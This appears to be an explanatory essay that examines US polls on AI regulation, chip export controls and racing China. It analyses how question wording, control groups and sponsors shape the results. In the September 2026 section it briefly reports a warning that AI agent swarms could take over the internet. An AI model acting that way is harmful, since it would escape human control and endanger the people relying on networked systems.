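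Voters also support specific bills, according to the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). The poll found that 66% supported more congressional oversight of chip exports, 63% supported requiring allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, and 60% supported security checks that would help catch smuggled chips. At most 15% opposed each bill. Most respondents had probably not heard of the bills before, so their answers depended heavily on how AIPI described them.

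American Compass made the choice harder by offering a compromise. In its poll, 58% would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would sell only less advanced ones, and 9% would sell the best. Half of Democrats and 67% of Republicans chose the full ban. This too was a commissioned poll, and American Compass campaigns for a complete ban, but respondents read arguments for each option. *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which is not an AI advocacy group, also reports that the parties agree on restricting technology exports. Only 34% of the Council's respondents wanted broad cuts in trade with China, so support for limits on technology isn't just general hostility to trade.

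People can support limits on chip sales to China without accepting the race argument. American Compass asked respondents who opposed at least some of these sales which reason they found most convincing. Of those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, 18% chose China's record of taking American companies' technology, and 17% chose the need to build the biggest possible lead in a race with China.

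More Americans favor keeping the US lead in AI by slowing China down than by speeding America up. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute described two ways to "help the US retain a lead over China". Export controls and security requirements that would slow China down got 45%, subsidies and lighter regulation that would speed America up got 25%, and 30% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically. Both options assumed that keeping the lead was the goal, so the result doesn't show whether people would give up the lead for safety. The second option also combined subsidies with deregulation, so people who liked only one of them had less reason to choose it.

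A country's lead depends on both sides' speed, which is why someone can consistently favor safety rules at home and limits on China:

new lead = old lead + delay to China − delay at home

If safety rules delayed American companies by six months and export controls delayed Chinese ones by eight, the American lead would grow by two months. A person can also support both policies because they think powerful AI is dangerous. That belief gives them a reason to want American companies to test their models and a reason to keep the technology from a government they distrust.

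Many voters support both AI guardrails and export controls. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, 78% preferred mandatory guardrails to no regulation and 64% supported export controls, so at least 42% chose both. That minimum is 43% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans.

Slowing AI at home while restricting exports protects the US lead only if the export controls slow China down. Critics argue that controls push other countries to build their own AI industries. If so, China's delay could shrink while the US delay remained. AIPI included the critics' argument in its export control question, and 64% still supported the controls.

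## How do both sides use the polls, and how much depends on the wording?

Wording probably explains many of the disagreements between polls on racing China, but the polls usually also differ in date, sample and the policies covered. A few surveys give more direct evidence of how arguments and question order affect answers.

### Does hearing about China change people's minds?

In May 2024, the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates asked 2,000 registered voters the same question twice in one online survey. People chose between policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that put limits on its development. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* gives the results:

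| Preferred policy | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

In between, voters read that slowing AI in the United States could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% picked Chinese leadership and 36% picked rapid development at home. They also said how much they trusted the party to comply with international limits.

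America's New Majority Project says 14% of Americans changed their opinion. The share was at least 16%, because support for limits fell by 16 points, and it was higher if some people also moved the other way.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to China, because the survey had no control group. A control group would have answered the same question twice with unrelated questions in between, which would allow this calculation:

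effect of the China questions = change in the main group − change in the control group

Some people may change their answer when they hear a question again because they guess that the pollster expects a new one, or because they think harder the second time. If a control group that didn't hear the China questions had also moved four points toward speed, those questions would account for only ten of the 14 points. Even then, we couldn't tell how much of the shift came from the mention of China, the claim that slowing down would put it ahead, or the reminder that its government might cheat.

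The age pattern is some evidence that China affected people's answers. Support for speed rose from 14% to 30% among baby boomers and older voters, but only from 34% to 35% among Gen Z, who were also the least worried about Chinese leadership. If people had changed their answers only because the question was repeated, Gen Z's answers should probably have changed too. The evidence is weak, though, because only about 300 respondents were under 30.

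Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did use a control group in a 2018 experiment, which GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes. Everyone read that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. The control group read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles, which Zhang and Dafoe assigned at random:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a senior national security official.
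- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, with a quote from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

People then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so people's views on investment barely predicted their views on cooperation. GovAI concludes that many people didn't see the two policies as mutually exclusive. That's plausible, but careless answers would also push the correlation toward zero.

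Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The article about staying ahead of China changed little. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had already read about an arms race with China, so the experiment measured only what each article added to that. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the 2024 poll. Oddly, Hawking's article had little effect, though it contained the same warning as Musk's. With three articles and two statements, Zhang and Dafoe had six chances to find an effect, so the one they found could be partly luck.

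### What happens when people hear both sides?

In real debates, people hear both the race argument and replies to it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey closer to that situation. In summer 2025, University of Maryland researchers briefed 1,202 adults on several proposals and gave them arguments for and against the proposals. Experts from each side had reviewed the material.

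One proposal would require AI that makes decisions about things like hiring and health care to pass a government test before use. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against such regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. In the end, 79% supported the tests, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. At least 38% (59 + 79 − 100) therefore found an opposing argument convincing but still supported the tests.

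Those tests were about discrimination, legal violations and security flaws, so they have little to do with China. The survey's question about an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire without human control, is closer to the race argument. Respondents read that limits could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, but 74% still wanted the United States to work toward a treaty, down from 81% in 2024. The researchers recruited respondents from opt-in panels. Every respondent read the arguments, so we can't tell whether reading them raised or lowered support.

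The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tried a different check in June 2026, asking about government oversight in eight ways:

| Oversight option | Alternative or objection | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
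| Formal review, like that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Red tape, slower innovation | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government security testing | Government influence, slower American development | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute concludes that support for oversight persists across framings, which is fair for the objections it included. But the questions describe different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the 19-point range. The order of the questions may also have mattered, because the one with the lowest support came first and the two with the highest support came last, after people had read several times about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

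The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection. Its introduction lists losing ground to China among the skeptics' arguments, but none of the eight questions mentions this. The closest, about helping companies, refers to "foreign competitors". When AIPI did include the argument about China, in its question on international safety standards, support was 55%, lower than for any of the eight. The lower support could be due to the China argument, or to people disliking international agreements.

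### How do advocates of speed use polls?

TechNet, the technology trade association, used its November 2025 poll to argue for a single national policy on AI. For the poll, Morning Consult asked voters to choose between a national policy and 50 states setting their own, and 71% chose the national policy. When it asked again near the end of the survey, 75% chose it, a net change of 82 people out of 1,978. TechNet lists only the 75% in its key findings.

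Between the two questions, voters answered about a dozen others. Most suggested that separate state laws would hurt start-ups, weaken security or help China, and only one included an argument for letting states lead. The 71% was itself measured after questions about China winning the race and about a national standard keeping the country competitive, so the four-point change reflects only the effect of the later questions. Neither version offered a "don't know" option, although up to 22% chose that answer on related questions.

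The larger problem is that a national policy could be strict, so someone who wants mandatory safety tests in every state could choose the same answer as someone who wants almost no rules. People can also want a national policy eventually and state laws until then. In June 2026, AIPI found that only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress acted and 20% would simply let them set their own rules. So TechNet has good evidence that voters like the idea of one national policy, but not that they want light regulation or want to block state laws before Congress replaces them.

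TechNet also reports that 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, but 48% of the same sample said the United States was leading. At least 17% must have given both answers, and they were probably worried that the country might fall behind. The 69% figure therefore doesn't show that most voters thought the United States was already behind.

Pollsters can overstate their findings even when nobody with a stake in the issue funds the poll. RAND initiated its 2025 survey itself and funded it with its own income and philanthropic gifts. Under the heading "Public and Policy In Sync", RAND wrote that Americans appear to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. It based this on its two importance questions. The answers support the Action Plan's goal of American leadership, but neither question covered removing regulations, one of the plan's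 main methods. Neither covered other goals either, several of which ranked above competition with China in a later AP-NORC poll, as Fortune reported.

### How do advocates of caution use polls?

AIPI released its June 2024 poll through TIME. TIME reported that most voters were skeptical of racing ahead "unconstrained by domestic regulations" to compete with China, and presented this as a rejection of the technology industry's argument that regulation could give China the advantage. The poll shows that few people want to go as fast as possible, but its questions didn't mention the risk of losing ground to China.

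Daniel Colson, AIPI's executive director, told TIME that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" between stopping AI and letting the industry do as it liked. A middle option can look attractive partly because of the extremes around it. Answers in AIPI's own June 2026 survey changed with the alternative offered. A ban on new data centers in people's communities had 57% support when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

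In March 2026, Semafor published an article headlined *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Jones (2026) reported that more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned the poll. The result appears to compare answers to separate questions. If so, many people could have supported both the protections and leading China, and the poll wouldn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

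"Guardrails" can also mean something quite different from slowing AI down. An earlier poll of 2024 Trump voters, conducted for the same campaign, suggests what the campaign meant by the word. According to Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025), 87% agreed that developers should get permission before training on writers' and artists' work, and that guardrails should protect people from exploitation. Someone could agree with both and still want the United States to build more powerful AI than China as soon as possible.

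Change Research has better evidence against the race argument, because its April 2026 question mentioned that the US might lose its lead to China. It presented the result as a response to Trump, Republican senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who had all argued that regulation risks America's lead. According to Change Research, voters who weigh the trade-off directly "consistently choose rules and regulation". But Trump, Cruz and Sacks were predicting the effects of regulation, and a poll can show that voters would accept the risk, not that the risk is small. "Consistently" is also a bit strong, given the milder trade-off in the firm's 2025 survey and Public First's opposite result.

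### The September 2026 dispute

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in an essay on 12 September 2026 that within six to 12 months, AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing a slowdown. Trump objected on 13 September that the United States had to keep its lead over China, and he blamed "negative forces" for raising fears about things he said wouldn't happen, according to *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* (Hürriyet Daily News).

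Sacks objected instead that companies worried about their unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and he accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer rivals. His argument doesn't address China or Amodei's point that one company slowing down alone would not be enough. Amodei also wanted negotiations with China, so Trump's objection applies mainly to a slowdown that China doesn't join. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that neither president seemed interested in a slowdown.

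Commentators soon used polls to argue that Trump was out of step with the public. On 14 September, CNN's Harry Enten said that Trump was "in one galaxy" and the American people in another. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) contrasted Enten's figures with Trump's argument about beating China. Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI exceeded approval by 34 points. By 54% to 15%, voters preferred candidates who opposed local data centers to candidates who supported them, and 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

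A week later, Zapler (2026) wrote in *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* that Trump had put himself "directly at odds with voter sentiment" by rejecting the AI leaders' pleas for regulation. Zapler cited UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), which found that 57% thought Trump had handled AI poorly and 23% thought he had handled it well. It also found that 11% would support an AI data center in their community and 65% would oppose one.

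These polls show that Trump's handling of AI was unpopular, but the results that Enten and Zapler cited were not about China or a slowdown. Opponents of local data centers told the UMass Poll that they worried about natural resources, land use and utility bills, and that they distrusted AI and the industry. Someone could object to a nearby data center for any of these reasons and still agree with Trump about China. The UMass results came out two days after Amodei's essay, so most people had probably answered before the dispute began.

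A question in a 15–16 September poll was closer to the dispute. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a results sheet with no named sponsor, 76% of 1,007 likely voters said they prioritized safety in AI and 12% said innovation, while 55% thought Trump prioritized innovation and 13% safety. That suggests a gap between Trump's priorities and voters', although the question didn't mention China or any drawback to choosing safety. Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18% but approved of Trump's AI policy by 40% to 18%. Either many of them don't see a conflict, or the issue doesn't affect their opinion of him much.

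Disapproval of Trump also didn't give Democrats an advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll that week, voters trusted Republicans more than Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. This gives Trump's defenders some support, but voters who trust Republicans on AI don't necessarily agree with Trump about China.

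### How much do sponsors and weak opinions matter?

Each side can point out that the other's sponsors chose the questions, the answer options, the order and which numbers to put in the headline, and may have left some results unpublished. Both sides also have plenty of money for polls. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that Leading the Future, a political group that favors rapid development, and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Public First Action, which advocates for AI safety and is separate from the polling firm Public First, had more than $50 million available, and Anthropic had given it $20 million. These totals are for political work in general, so they don't show how much either group spends on polling.

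The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) defends its method by citing a 2023 test in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word. AIPI reports that the results were close. This is a good reason to trust its panels, but it can't show whether the questions were fair, because YouGov used the same ones.

Polls that neither side commissioned also found majority support for regulation. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Earlier that year, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties and independents. So sponsorship probably doesn't explain the general majority for regulation. Advocates of speed can still reply that these results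 don't show what people would give up to get regulation.

They can also argue that many people haven't thought much about the choice. In the Napolitan News Service (2026) poll, 23% weren't sure whether limited or strict regulation was the bigger risk. At least 16% of the voters in the 2024 before-and-after test changed their answer within a single survey. If a few sentences about China can do that, a national campaign built around the race argument might change more minds, although people would also hear from the other side.

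Weak opinions are also a problem for advocates of speed, because people who moved toward speed after a few questions could move back as easily. When people heard both sides, the totals were fairly stable. The Program for Public Consultation found 81% support for government tests in 2024 and 79% in 2025, though individuals could have switched in opposite directions without changing the totals much. Even after questions about the danger of Chinese leadership, voters in the 2024 test preferred limits by 50% to 33%. America's New Majority Project said that the threat from China could soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development was "still a minority position".
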